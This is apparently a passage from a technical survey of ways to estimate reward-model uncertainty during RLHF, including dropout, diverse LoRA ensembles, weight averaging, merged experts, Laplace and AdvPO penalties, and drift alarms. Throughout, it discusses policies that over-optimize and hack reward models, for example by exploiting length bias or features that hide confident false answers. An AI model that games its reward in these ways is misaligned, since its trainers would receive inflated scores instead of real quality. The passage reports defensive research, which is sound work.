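Dropout randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero at each training step, so the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally switch it off after training. If they leave it on, repeated passes over the same response give different scores, and the spread of those scores can serve as an uncertainty estimate. This method, Monte Carlo dropout, needs no extra weights and only one training run.

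Dropout saves computation only if it is applied late in the network. With dropout in every layer, five scores take five full passes. *RewardUQ* describes a version that applies dropout just before the final layer, so the backbone runs once and only the final layer is repeated. That version computes its rewards from a policy trained with DPO, so it also needs the reference model's probabilities.

The spread has a weaker connection to missing knowledge than the spread of separately trained models. Suppose a linear head receives features $z$, and dropout removes each one with probability $p$ and scales up the rest to compensate. The variance of the score is then

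$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i \theta_i^2z_i^2 .$$

The developers choose $p$, and the formula does not include the amount of training data, so more data changes the variance only if it changes the weights or the features. *POETS* makes a similar objection, citing earlier work in which dropout's uncertainty did not start high and then fall as the model learned.

The costs of these methods for five members and a 7-billion-parameter backbone are:

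| Method | Weights stored | Backbone passes per response | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward models | 35 billion | 5 | Five full runs |
| Linear heads | 7 billion + 20,000 | 1 | About one run |
| Adapters in every layer | 7 billion + 21 million | 5 | Five runs that update few weights |
| Dropout before the head | 7 billion | 1 | One run |
| Dropout in every layer | 7 billion | 5 | One run |

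### Pushing adapters apart

Adapters with different random starts may still learn nearly the same thing. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary LoRA ensembles gave unsatisfactory uncertainty estimates. They suspected that the members were too similar because each learns only a small update to the same network, so they added a training term that rewards adapters for using different directions.

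For each adapted weight matrix, they stack the $A$ matrices of all the members into one tall matrix $\mathbf A$. If the members are identical, stacking them adds no new directions, so $\mathbf A$ has the same rank as a single adapter. If they are all different, the rank can be as high as the sum of the members' ranks. Maximizing a rank directly is computationally intractable, so the researchers use the nuclear norm $\|\mathbf A\|_*$, the sum of the matrix's singular values. Training maximizes

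$$\sum\ln\sigma\big(\bar r(x,y^+)-\bar r(x,y^-)\big)+\lambda\,\frac{\|\mathbf A\|_*}{\|\mathbf A\|_F},$$

with the second term averaged over the adapted matrices. Here $\bar r$ is the members' average score, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the diversity term. The Frobenius norm $\|\mathbf A\|_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, keeps the adapters from raising the term simply by growing.

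For two rank-1 adapters, each with a single row of length 1, the singular values are $\sqrt2$ and 0 if the rows are identical, so the ratio is 1. If the rows are perpendicular, both singular values are 1 and the ratio is $2/\sqrt2\approx1.41$. For five adapters of rank 8, the ratio can reach 6.3, but at most 2.8 if the adapters are identical.

Adapters that use different directions can still make the same errors. For example, two adapters can both learn to favor long responses from different features that indicate length. The first term of the objective also depends only on the members' average score, so adding any function to one member's score and subtracting it from another's leaves the term unchanged. The preference data therefore does not directly control how much the members disagree, and their disagreement partly reflects the random starts and the diversity term.

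The policy's reward is

$$\bar r-\beta_2(u-\bar u),$$

where $u$ is the standard deviation of the members' scores and $\bar u$ its running average over earlier responses. This is close to the variance penalty described earlier. Zhai and colleagues add it because the KL penalty can fail on bad responses. The KL charge on a single response is negative if the policy gives the response a lower probability than the original model did. When the policy happens to produce such a response, it receives a bonus, even if the response is poor and the reward model overrates it.

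They tested five adapters on two tasks. For Reddit summaries, the policy had 1.3 billion parameters and the reward model about 350 million, and a 6-billion-parameter gold model relabeled the preference data. For helpful replies, the policy and reward model were both Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters each, and people labeled the preference data. The number of trainable weights in the adapters was 4.53 percent of the smaller reward model's total and 1.25 percent of the larger one's.

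On the human-labeled data, accuracy was 68.5 percent for a fully fine-tuned reward model, 71.0 for an ordinary LoRA ensemble and 72.0 for the diverse one. On the summaries, accuracy was 69.4 percent for full fine-tuning and 69.7 for both ensembles. All the calibration errors were close to 0.5, which is very poor, so the small differences between them mean little.

The diversity term had a clearer effect during optimization. The ordinary ensemble's uncertainty rose quickly while the policy was still improving, up to a KL divergence of about 50, so it hardly distinguished good responses from the over-optimized ones that appeared between 50 and 100. The diverse ensemble's uncertainty rose gradually throughout.

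When the policy trained on the diverse ensemble's average score, the gold score for summaries still peaked and then declined. Subtracting the ensemble's uncertainty from that average prevented the decline across four seeds, although the policy ended with a lower proxy reward. This is some of the better evidence for penalizing disagreement, because the runs with and without the penalty used the same kind of ensemble. However, the gold model that scored the results also produced the training labels, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments.

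On both tasks, the full method reached higher gold scores than standard RLHF. It both replaced a single fully fine-tuned reward model with an ensemble and added the penalty, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that computing the nuclear norm takes extra time and that the penalty may discourage good responses.

### The pretraining that all members share

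Heads, adapters and dropout all use one backbone, so they cannot reproduce the advantage that separately pretrained members had in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. *Soft Specialists* (2026) also treats disagreement among adapters as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, and it describes its ensemble as a distribution over adaptations of a model rather than over whole models.

Developers can still vary the fine-tuning. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) gives each of its five adapters a different rank, from 4 to 16, or a different set of layers to modify. It also varies the learning rates and seeds, and resamples the training data for each adapter. The members then reflect different reasonable choices about fine-tuning. Unlike the nuclear norm, this approach needs no extra training term, but every member still starts from the same pretrained features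 and may inherit the same mistakes.

### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging uses this similarity instead of fighting it. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tune several reward models from one pretrained language model and average them weight by weight. If member $i$ has weights $\phi_i$, the merged model has

$$\bar\phi=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i .$$

It has the size and running cost of one member, although developers still have to train all $M$.

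Averaging weights is not generally the same as averaging scores, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. The two nearly coincide when the members are close together. Write each member's weights as $\phi_i=\bar\phi+\delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is its distance from the average, and expand its score around the merged model:

$$r_{\phi_i}=r_{\bar\phi}+\nabla r_{\bar\phi}\cdot\delta_i+\tfrac12\,\delta_i^{\top}H\delta_i+\dots$$

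$\nabla r_{\bar\phi}$ contains the derivatives of the score with respect to the weights, and $H$ contains the second derivatives. The distances from an average add up to zero, so the first-order terms cancel when one averages over the members:

$$\frac1M\sum_i r_{\phi_i}=r_{\bar\phi}+\frac1{2M}\sum_i\delta_i^{\top}H\delta_i+\dots$$

The merged model's score therefore differs from the members' average only by terms of second order and higher. The disagreement behaves differently. To first order, member $i$ differs from the average score by $\nabla r_{\bar\phi}\cdot\delta_i$, so the variance of the scores is

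$$D\approx\frac1M\sum_i\big(\nabla r_{\bar\phi}\cdot\delta_i\big)^2 .$$

Computing it requires the individual $\delta_i$, which merging discards. Many different sets of members have the same average weights, so we can't recover the original set from the merged model.

A model with a single weight $\phi$ and the score $\phi^2$ shows both effects. Two members with weights 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.81 and 1.21, so their scores have an average of 1.01 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The merged model has weight 1 and scores 1.00, close to the average score. Merging two members that both have weight 1 gives the same model, although the standard deviation of their scores is 0.

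The approximation requires the members' weights to be close together. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) justifies a first-order expansion for LoRA ensembles by citing evidence that adapters usually stay close to the pretrained model. Ramé and colleagues rely on a related finding, linear mode connectivity. When the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network are interpolated, the resulting model is at least as accurate as the same interpolation of the two models' accuracies. This does not hold for networks trained from scratch, even if they start from the same random weights. Separately pretrained reward models, which gave Eisenstein and colleagues their best results, are therefore unsuitable for this kind of merging.

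Averaging identical members would not help either, so *WARM* varies them within these limits. The training runs use different data orders and slightly different learning rates and dropout rates. They can also start from different checkpoints of the supervised fine-tuning that precedes reward modeling, a variation named Baklava because its diagram is diamond-shaped like the pastry.

### What merging removes and what it keeps

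Ramé and colleagues compared weight averaging with score averaging on 92,000 pairs of summaries unlike the training data. The two had nearly the same accuracy, as the expansion predicts. But when the researchers flipped 25 percent of the training labels, the weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the flipped labels than the averaged scores did and was more accurate on the unfamiliar summaries.

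They explain this with a simplified two-layer model. Suppose each training run learns to detect feature $j$ with probability $p_j$, and only runs that detect the feature give it weight in the last layer. Averaging many models' scores makes the feature's influence proportional to $p_j$. Averaging their weights instead scales the feature by $p_j$ in both layers, so its influence is proportional to $p_j^2$. A feature that 90 percent of runs learn then has an influence of 0.81, and one that 10 percent learn has 0.01. Averaging weights instead of scores therefore raises the ratio between their influences from 9 to 81.

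Features that only a few runs learn often come from memorized noise, so suppressing them makes the reward model more robust. But averaging barely reduces a bias that nearly every run learns, since its $p_j$ is close to 1. It also weakens useful features. If half the runs learn one, its contribution drops from a half to a quarter. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every reward model relies on the length of a summary, the merged model probably will too.

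### RLHF with merged reward models

The main *WARM* experiments used small PaLM models to summarize Reddit posts. A larger PaLM model labeled the preference data and later judged the policies' summaries. A separate reward model, larger than the ones being merged, provided a control score during training.

With a single reward model, the control score rose and then collapsed. Merging more models raised the peak and delayed the decline. Merging six was enough to reach the highest peak, and merging ten only delayed the decline further, perhaps because the last four models were less accurate. Summaries from the policy trained against six merged models were preferred to the starting model's 99.8 percent of the time after 3,500 steps. That policy also won 79.4 percent of comparisons with a policy trained against the best single reward model. With best-of-n sampling, Ramé and colleagues report win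 rates of up to 92.5 percent over randomly chosen summaries.

Merging two reward models also led to better policies than averaging the scores of two separate models, which the first-order argument does not explain. Merging may help because it suppresses features that only one run learned, which matters more as the policy moves away from the training data. The researchers did not run larger score ensembles because of the computation required, so it is unknown how six merged models compare with six averaged scores. The same judge produced the training labels and the win rates, so the win rates could not reveal biases that the reward models learned from it.

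### Merging experts inside one model

Developers can also create varied copies of a model's layers and merge them within a single training run. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) describes such a method, which first appeared in December 2025. It starts with a fine-tuned language model and copies each feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately, into eight "experts". One shared expert processes every token and always has a weight of 0.75. For each token, a small router picks two, four or six of the other seven and divides the remaining 0.25 among them. The experts start out identical and become different as the model learns from preference data.

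After training, the researchers merge the experts of each layer into one:

$$\Theta_{\text{merged}}=0.75\,\Theta_0+\sum_{e=1}^{7}g_e\Theta_e,\qquad \sum_{e=1}^{7} g_e=0.25,$$

where $\Theta_0$ contains the shared expert's weights. They learn the $g_e$ from 1,000 preference pairs while everything else stays fixed. Before merging, the weights on the seven experts depend on the token. Afterward they are the same for every token, so the merged model only loosely approximates the one that was trained.

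For a reward model with 1.1 billion parameters, training took about two hours, compared with one hour for an ordinary reward model and four hours for an ensemble of four. The merged model scored a batch of 32 responses in 382 milliseconds, the same as an ordinary reward model. The unmerged experts took 914 milliseconds and the ensemble took 1,544.

Fu and Xue then trained policies with PPO and tracked a gold score from a 13-billion-parameter reward model. With an ordinary reward model, the gold score rose early and then collapsed. With merged experts, it declined after its peak but stayed well above the ordinary model's result. Merged models trained with four or six active experts generally led to higher gold scores than a four-member ensemble whose scores were combined by mean, minimum or variance penalty. They also generally outperformed *WARM* with three members.

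The differences between the final policies were smaller when GPT-4.1 nano judged them. With six active experts, the policy won 36.4 percent of comparisons with the ordinary reward model's policy and lost 21.3 percent, with the rest tied. Against the policy trained on the ensemble's mean, it won 22.0 percent and lost 17.6 percent. With four active experts, it won only 11.8 percent against that policy and lost 17.1 percent. Both versions beat the policies trained with the minimum and the variance penalty by wider margins, so the mean was again the strongest ensemble rule.

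The method's results also depend on its settings. With a shared weight of 0.1 instead of 0.75, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold score fell. In one comparison, which used six active experts, the merged model's gold score peaked higher but then declined, while the unmerged model's generally kept rising.

The reward models were also weak. Given a more helpful and a less helpful reply, the ordinary model picked the more helpful one 44.6 percent of the time, which is worse than chance, and the best merged model did so 57.6 percent of the time. The advantage may not carry over to stronger reward models.

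### Choosing between robustness and a warning

A merged reward model gives more robust scores and takes only as much compute to run as a single model, but it doesn't show when its members would have disagreed. The formula that Hahami and colleagues derive for combining scores penalizes the spread among them, but a merged model gives only one score. Ramé and colleagues list the loss of information about disagreement as a limitation, but point to Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that plain averaging often does about as well.

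Merging reward models therefore suits a training run where the main risk is noise that each model has memorized differently, but not one where the developer wants to know when the policy's responses have become unfamiliar or which ones to send to human raters. Several heads on one backbone can provide that information and take almost as little compute to run as a merged model, but only for differences that the backbone's features capture.

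With adapters, developers could merge the ensemble members and still keep them separately. They could add the average of the members' products $B_iA_i$ to the frozen weights and use this merged model to score every response. The separate adapters take up only tens of megabytes, so developers could keep them and run all five members on a small sample of responses, as they could with the teacher of a distilled student. The sample would show whether disagreement among the members was rising, but the policy would still receive the merged score for every response, including those on which the members disagree.

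## Reading uncertainty from a single reward model

Heads, adapters and dropout produce several scores for a response and measure their spread. For a linear head, developers can instead calculate uncertainty from the features of the training data, without a second head or score. They can add this calculation to a reward model they have already trained.

### Familiar and unfamiliar features

Let $e$ be the list of $d$ features that the backbone produces for a prompt and response, and let $\theta$ be the head's weights, so that the score is $\theta\cdot e$. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, measure the uncertainty of this score by

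$$U=b\sqrt{e^{\top}M^{-1}e},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_i e_ie_i^{\top}.$$

The sum covers every preferred and rejected response in the preference data. Each outer product $e_ie_i^{\top}$ contains the products of all pairs of features, so $M$ measures how much training data lies in each direction of feature space. The term $\lambda I$ adds a small constant to the diagonal so that $M$ has an inverse, and $b$ sets the overall scale.

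Suppose there are only two features, 99 training responses all have the features $(1,0)$, and $\lambda=1$. Then

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.01&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A new response with features $(1,0)$ has an uncertainty of $0.1b$. One with features $(0,1)$, along the axis with no training data, has an uncertainty of $b$. Using 399 training responses instead of 99 would halve the first figure and leave the second unchanged. Dropout's variance does not depend as directly on the amount of data.

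The uncertainty along the unfamiliar axis depends entirely on $\lambda$, which the developers choose. With $\lambda=0.1$, the second response would be about 31 times as uncertain as the first.

The calculation adds very little compute to scoring a response. Developers compute $M^{-1}$ once, and each response then takes about $d^2$ multiplications. With 4,096 features, that is about 17 million, while a 7-billion-parameter backbone performs about 7 billion for every token it processes. The inverse takes up 67 megabytes at four bytes per number. However, developers need the features of the reward model's training data. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this data is often unavailable for third-party reward models.

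### The assumptions behind the formula

The formula comes from an inequality. If the true reward is $\theta^*\cdot e$ and the trained head has weights $\hat\theta$, then

$$|\theta^*\cdot e-\hat\theta\cdot e|\le\sqrt{(\theta^*-\hat\theta)^{\top}M(\theta^*-\hat\theta)}\;\sqrt{e^{\top}M^{-1}e}.$$

If the first square root is at most $b$ with high probability, the error in the score is at most $U$ with the same probability.

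The true reward may not be a linear function of a language model's features. The theorem in Zhang, Ton and colleagues' paper therefore assumes an infinitely wide network, for which the true reward is $\theta^*\cdot e$ plus a remainder that comes from errors in the features. The theorem bounds this remainder by a constant, which the researchers drop because it is the same for every response. However, the remainder itself can be large for one response and zero for another, and real networks are not infinitely wide. The researchers also chose $b$ by trying four values and keeping the one that worked best on validation data, rather than calculating it from the theorem.

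Another flaw in $M$ is that it counts single responses, while the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two responses in a pair. Suppose there are 100 preference pairs, each with one response at $(1,0.1)$ and the other at $(1,-0.1)$. With $\lambda=1$, $M$ has diagonal entries of 201 and 3, so the uncertainty for a response at $(1,0)$ is only $0.07b$. Yet the first feature cancels in every comparison, so the data contains no information about its weight. If the policy finds responses with more of this feature, their scores may be badly wrong while $U$ stays low.

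### Bayesian heads and the Laplace approximation

A Bayesian linear head leads to nearly the same formula and avoids the problem with single responses. It starts with a Gaussian prior over the weights and updates it using the preference data. The exact posterior is intractable, so researchers use the Laplace approximation, which replaces it with a Gaussian centered on the most probable weights. The covariance of this Gaussian is the inverse of how sharply the log-probability curves at that point. In directions where the curvature is sharp, small changes to the weights would fit the data much worse, so the uncertainty is small.

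In the version that *RewardUQ* describes, the curvature matrix and the resulting uncertainty are

$$H=\lambda I+\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,(e_i^+-e_i^-)(e_i^+-e_i^-)^{\top},\qquad u=\sqrt{e^{\top}H^{-1}e},$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of the human choice on pair $i$. The sum contains feature differences, so a feature that cancels in every pair stays uncertain. For the gap between two responses' scores, one puts the difference of their features in place of $e$, and any offset they share disappears.

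The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.25 for a pair with a predicted preference probability of 50 percent and 0.0099 for one with 99 percent. Take 99 pairs that each differ by one unit along the first axis, with $\lambda=1$. Uncertainty along the second axis is about 5 times that along the first if every prediction is 50 percent, but only 1.4 times if every prediction is 99 percent. A reward model that has overfitted its training pairs would therefore have almost the same uncertainty in every direction. *RewardUQ* leaves the factor out, which brings the ratio back to 10, because including it would mean recomputing the whole sum whenever the weights change.

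The Laplace approximation can also cover weights inside the backbone. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a reward model's LoRA adapters. The derivatives of the score with respect to the adapter weights replace $e$, so the estimate includes some of the uncertainty about the features.

Yang and colleagues tested this method with best-of-n in a setup similar to Coste and colleagues', with a reward model of only 70 million parameters. With the ordinary reward model, the gold score eventually fell as $n$ grew. Subtracting a multiple of the Laplace standard deviation or variance helped considerably, and the two penalties worked about equally well. They report that the method also gave the highest gold score in RLHF without a KL penalty.

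An ensemble of reward models did much better than a single one, and giving each member a Laplace penalty improved it further. The combined penalty assumes that the members' errors are independent, so it is too small if they share errors. The method also makes no use of the disagreement among the members' scores.

### AdvPO and the worst case for a whole policy

The simplest use of $U$ is to subtract it from each response's reward, as with an ensemble's standard deviation. Zhang, Ton and colleagues propose a less pessimistic method, Adversarial Policy Optimization (AdvPO). An imaginary adversary picks one set of head weights for the whole policy, from the region that the theorem considers plausible, to make the policy look as bad as possible on average. The policy's objective is

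$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta\cdot e]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\theta\cdot e]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The second term is the average score of a set of reference responses, such as the human-preferred ones in the data. Comparing against this average keeps the method from becoming too pessimistic, because the adversary's weights change the reference scores too.

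The minimum has a closed form. If $g$ is the average of the policy's features minus the average of the reference features, the adversary can lower the policy's advantage over the references by

$$b\sqrt{g^{\top}M^{-1}g}.$$

Penalizing each response separately would average the square roots computed for each response, instead of computing one square root from the average features. By the triangle inequality, the resulting penalty is always at least as large.

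In the example with two features, suppose half of a policy's responses differ from the references by $(0,1)$ and half by $(0,-1)$. Each response has an uncertainty of $b$, so penalizing them separately would give an average penalty of $b$. AdvPO's penalty is zero, because an error in the second feature's weight would raise the reward of one half as much as it lowers the reward of the other. If training shifts the policy until three quarters of its responses are of the first kind, $g$ becomes $(0,0.5)$ and the penalty rises to $0.5b$. The penalty reaches $b$ when all the responses are of that kind. AdvPO therefore penalizes a policy for shifting on average in an uncertain direction, but not for varied responses whose differences cancel out.

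Each response's share of the penalty is $b\,e^{\top}M^{-1}g/\sqrt{g^{\top}M^{-1}g}$, so applying the penalty is equivalent to scoring every response with the same altered head. Ono and colleagues object that using one worst case for all responses cannot separate reliable scores from unreliable ones. The penalty does vary between responses, but only with how far each response's features point in the direction the policy has moved overall. A rare exploit whose features point in a direction of their own incurs no penalty until the policy produces it often enough to shift the average.

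### How AdvPO compared with ensembles

Zhang, Ton and colleagues first checked whether $U$ rises when a policy over-optimizes. The policy and the reward model each had 7 billion parameters. A 13-billion-parameter gold model supplied the preference labels, and the researchers corrupted 30 percent of them. They ran PPO without a KL penalty and scored the policy's responses every ten steps.

On both assistant dialogues and summaries of Reddit posts, $U$ grew as the proxy reward diverged from the gold reward. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models, together about as large as the single model, tracked this gap less closely. On the summaries, it did not rise steadily with the gap, and using five such models did not help. This comparison holds memory roughly constant, so the result partly reflects the lower accuracy of each small model. The correlation over the course of training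 is also modest evidence, since anything that grows as a policy changes would correlate with a growing gap. It does not establish that $U$ identifies which responses to a given prompt are overrated.

The researchers also tried a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that compares each response's features with those of 2,000 training examples. It worked similarly on the dialogues. On the summaries, its uncertainty rose between steps 100 and 500, a false alarm because the proxy and gold rewards still agreed.

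In training against this reward model with plain PPO, the gold reward peaked and then declined. With AdvPO, the gold reward stayed high and the uncertainty of the policy's responses remained stable.

For a more realistic test, the researchers trained reward models on human preferences and compared the resulting policies on 200 assistant prompts and 100 Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, once in each order. When its two verdicts conflicted or it called a tie, three people voted. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost. The rest were ties.

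| Opponent of AdvPO | Assistant: won / lost | Summaries: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 39 |
| PPO with $U$ subtracted from each reward | 36.0 / 24.5 | 67 / 30 |
| PPO with penalty from three 3-billion-parameter models | 43.0 / 30.5 | 77 / 20 |
| PPO with penalty from five LoRA adapters | 65.5 / 19.0 | 84 / 16 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |

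On the summaries, much of AdvPO's advantage came from the reference responses. It led PPO by 57 points, but by only 16 when PPO used them too, and that smaller lead has a standard error of about 10 points because it rests on 100 prompts. On the assistant task, giving PPO the reference responses hardly changed the lead, from 11 points to 10. The choice of checkpoints may also have favored AdvPO. The researchers chose the PPO checkpoint with the highest proxy reward on validation prompts, which may already have been over-optimized. For AdvPO, they also required that the uncertainty had not kept rising.

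Subtracting $U$ from each reward is the closest substitute for an ensemble penalty. It beat the penalty from the three smaller models by 39.5 to 31.0 percent on the assistant task and by 64 to 26 percent on the summaries, so for the same memory, one larger model was at least a competitive source of uncertainty.

### Heads that predict a variance

A reward model can also output its own uncertainty as a second number. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) give an 8-billion-parameter model a head that predicts the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a Gaussian distribution over ratings for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. They train it to maximize the likelihood of human ratings under these distributions.

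Training teaches the head how much ratings scatter. Suppose raters give a certain kind of response a 2 half the time and a 4 half the time. The best fit is a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, whether there are 100 such ratings or 100,000. The variance therefore measures aleatoric uncertainty, as Lou and colleagues say. For responses unlike any in the data, training does not determine the variance, and the head could extrapolate to a low value as easily as a high one.

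The predicted variance happened to extrapolate well in their tests. They used arithmetic as a stand-in for unfamiliar text, because language models are bad at it, and the variance was much higher there than on ordinary inputs. To measure epistemic uncertainty deliberately, they trained three of these models with different seeds and took the largest difference between any two scores. This difference also rose on arithmetic, but this method needs as much compute as an ensemble.

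The single model's variance was still useful in training. In PPO, Lou and colleagues penalized responses whose predicted variance exceeded a threshold. Without the penalty, the policy beat its starting model in 60.2 percent of comparisons, and all three thresholds they tried gave higher win rates. In repeated rounds of DPO, training on all the pairs the reward model labeled made the policy worse, but training on only the half with the lowest variance improved it. Dropping noisy labels can by itself improve training, so these gains do not show that the predicted variance reflects gaps in what the model has learned.

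A different loss can make the variance useless as a measure of uncertainty. Lou and colleagues also trained heads by drawing a score from the predicted distribution and minimizing its squared distance from the rating $R$. The expected loss is $(\mu-R)^2+\sigma^2$, so training pushes $\sigma$ toward zero. These heads ranked responses more accurately than those trained with the likelihood loss, but Lou and colleagues used the likelihood-trained heads whenever they needed an uncertainty estimate.

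*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* adds a calibration step. The method predicts quantiles of the reward and corrects them with conformal prediction, which adjusts intervals until they contain the intended share of held-out labels. GRPO then gives less weight to responses with uncertain rewards. The paper reports better calibration and less reward hacking than standard GRPO on three preference data sets. But conformal prediction guarantees coverage only for responses that resemble the held-out ones, and the policy's responses become less like those during training.

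### Working without the preference data

Developers who have a reward model but not its training data can still use its features. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty with the same square root as $U$, but builds the matrix from the starting policy's responses, which anyone can generate. The penalty then measures how unusual a response is for the starting policy, so it will be low for a kind of response that this policy often writes, even if no human ever compared two examples of it.

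Ono and colleagues use only the responses that the policy is currently producing. Their method, SignCert-PO, builds on a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. If the result, the advantage $A$, is positive, training makes the response more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. They ask how far the head's weights would have to move to flip that sign. For a response with features $e$ in a group with average features $\bar e$, the answer is

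$$\Delta=\frac{|A|}{\|e-\bar e\|}.$$

They then multiply each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta$. Suppose two responses both score 1 point above their group's mean, and their features lie at distances of 1 and 5 from the average. With $\epsilon=0.3$, the first response's advantage becomes 0.7. The second's becomes −0.5, so training makes that response less likely despite its high score. The calculation treats every direction in feature space alike, so $\Delta$ measures how fragile a score is rather than how much data supports it.

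### A 2026 comparison during RLHF

Ono and colleagues also ran the most informative recent test of AdvPO, using their own reimplementation. The table gives the percentage of post-training responses that a gold model preferred to reference responses. The ensemble penalty used three reward models, each smaller than the single reward model in the other columns.

| Policy and task | Before RLHF | No protection | Ensemble penalty | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
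|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, summaries | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, instructions | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

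AdvPO did better than the ensemble penalty in four of the six settings. Compared with unprotected training, it did much better with the smallest policy, about the same with the 3-billion-parameter policy on summaries, and clearly worse with the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Many of the ensemble and AdvPO figures come from one seed, and the researchers tuned every method on the same gold score they reported. In the first row, an ensemble of three full-sized members did no better than the one with small members, so member size did not cause the collapse. A judge from an unrelated model family ranked the methods in the same order there.

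In the comparison, an AdvPO training step took 45 to 53 percent longer than one without protection, which weakens the claim that AdvPO is lightweight. The ensemble of smaller models and SignCert-PO added almost no time. Calculating $U$ takes little compute, but the optimization around it may take a lot.

SignCert-PO usually did best, although it doesn't use the reward model's training data. This suggests that comparing each response with others to the same prompt matters more than accounting exactly for that data, though a better implementation of AdvPO might narrow the gap. SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty. When the KL coefficient was only 0.001, the gold reward collapsed both with and without SignCert-PO.

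### Hacks with familiar features

All the methods that use only the last layer take the features as given. If the backbone maps an exploit to the features $(1,0)$ in the first example, the exploit's uncertainty is $0.1b$, the same as for a good response of the most familiar kind. More training data along that axis would lower the exploit's uncertainty further. *From Curiosity to Caution* states that a penalty works only if the uncertainty is small on typical responses and large on atypical ones. These methods can fail that condition because a response that is atypical to a human reader can still have typical features.

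The error in this case is in the remainder, which the infinite-width theorem bounds by a constant and AdvPO drops. A confidence region for the weights assumes that some set of weights gives the right reward, but no set does if the features don't distinguish a true statement from a confident false one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, accordingly treats reward hacking as a problem of making decisions with a misspecified model. An ensemble whose members were pretrained separately has some chance of catching such an exploit, because another member's features may distinguish the true statement from the false one.

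Ono and colleagues prove that considering only changes to the head can overstate a score's robustness but never understate it. To see how much this affects the ranking of responses by $\Delta$, they added random noise to all of a reward model's weights. Responses with a larger $\Delta$ kept the sign of their advantage more often, with a rank correlation of 0.72, so the last layer carries a good deal of information about the rest of the network's sensitivity. But random noise does not create features that the backbone lacks, so the test does not cover exploits that depend on a missing feature.

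Better features would address the cause. *RewardUQ* found that methods with a fixed backbone work much better when that backbone has already been trained as a reward model, although it did not test them during reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds each reward from a small number of non-negative factors to reduce the influence of spurious cues such as length and style. It reports substantially less over-optimization.

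Developers can also retrain the reward model on the policy's own responses, which trains the backbone to separate exploits from good answers. In Ono and colleagues' experiments with the smallest policy, periodic retraining raised the win rate of unprotected training from 21.0 to 57.6 percent, nearly as much as SignCert-PO did. Combining the two methods raised it to 62.3 percent, although the results with retraining come from a single seed.

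New labels are most useful where the reward model is wrong, and uncertainty can help find some of those places. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends only the uncertain cases to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, and gets better results than sending the same number of randomly chosen cases. The judge would not see an exploit with familiar features, because the reward model would score it with confidence. Developers who use this method should therefore also have the judge check a random sample of the confidently scored responses.

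## Detecting drift away from the training data

The uncertainty of a single response is a noisy indicator of its quality, but the average uncertainty over several hundred responses is much less noisy, so developers can track that average to detect drift.

During RLHF, every update changes the policy's responses, so developers know that drift is happening and need to measure how far it has gone. After deployment, drift comes from outside, for example when users bring new topics or languages. It may not happen for months, so an alarm tests whether anything has changed at all. Unlike the policy's drift, this outside drift is usually unrelated to the reward model's errors.

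### An alarm for windows of inputs

The simplest alarm compares recent inputs with a reference set:

1. Run the ensemble, or its compressed substitute, on held-out inputs like those in the training data. Record the mean disagreement $m$ and its standard deviation $s$.
2. Choose a window size $n$ and set the threshold at $m+3s/\sqrt n$.
3. Collect the next $n$ inputs and average their disagreement.
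4. Raise an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold, then start the next window.

The reference inputs have to be held out, since the members' close agreement on their own training data would make the threshold too low.

Suppose the reference mean is 0.20, the standard deviation is 0.10, and each window holds 400 independent inputs. The standard error of a window's average is $0.10/\sqrt{400}=0.005$, so a threshold three standard errors above the mean is 0.215. If a new kind of input has an average disagreement of 0.50, the alarm has an even chance of going off when 5 percent of the window is new and almost always goes off at 10 percent.

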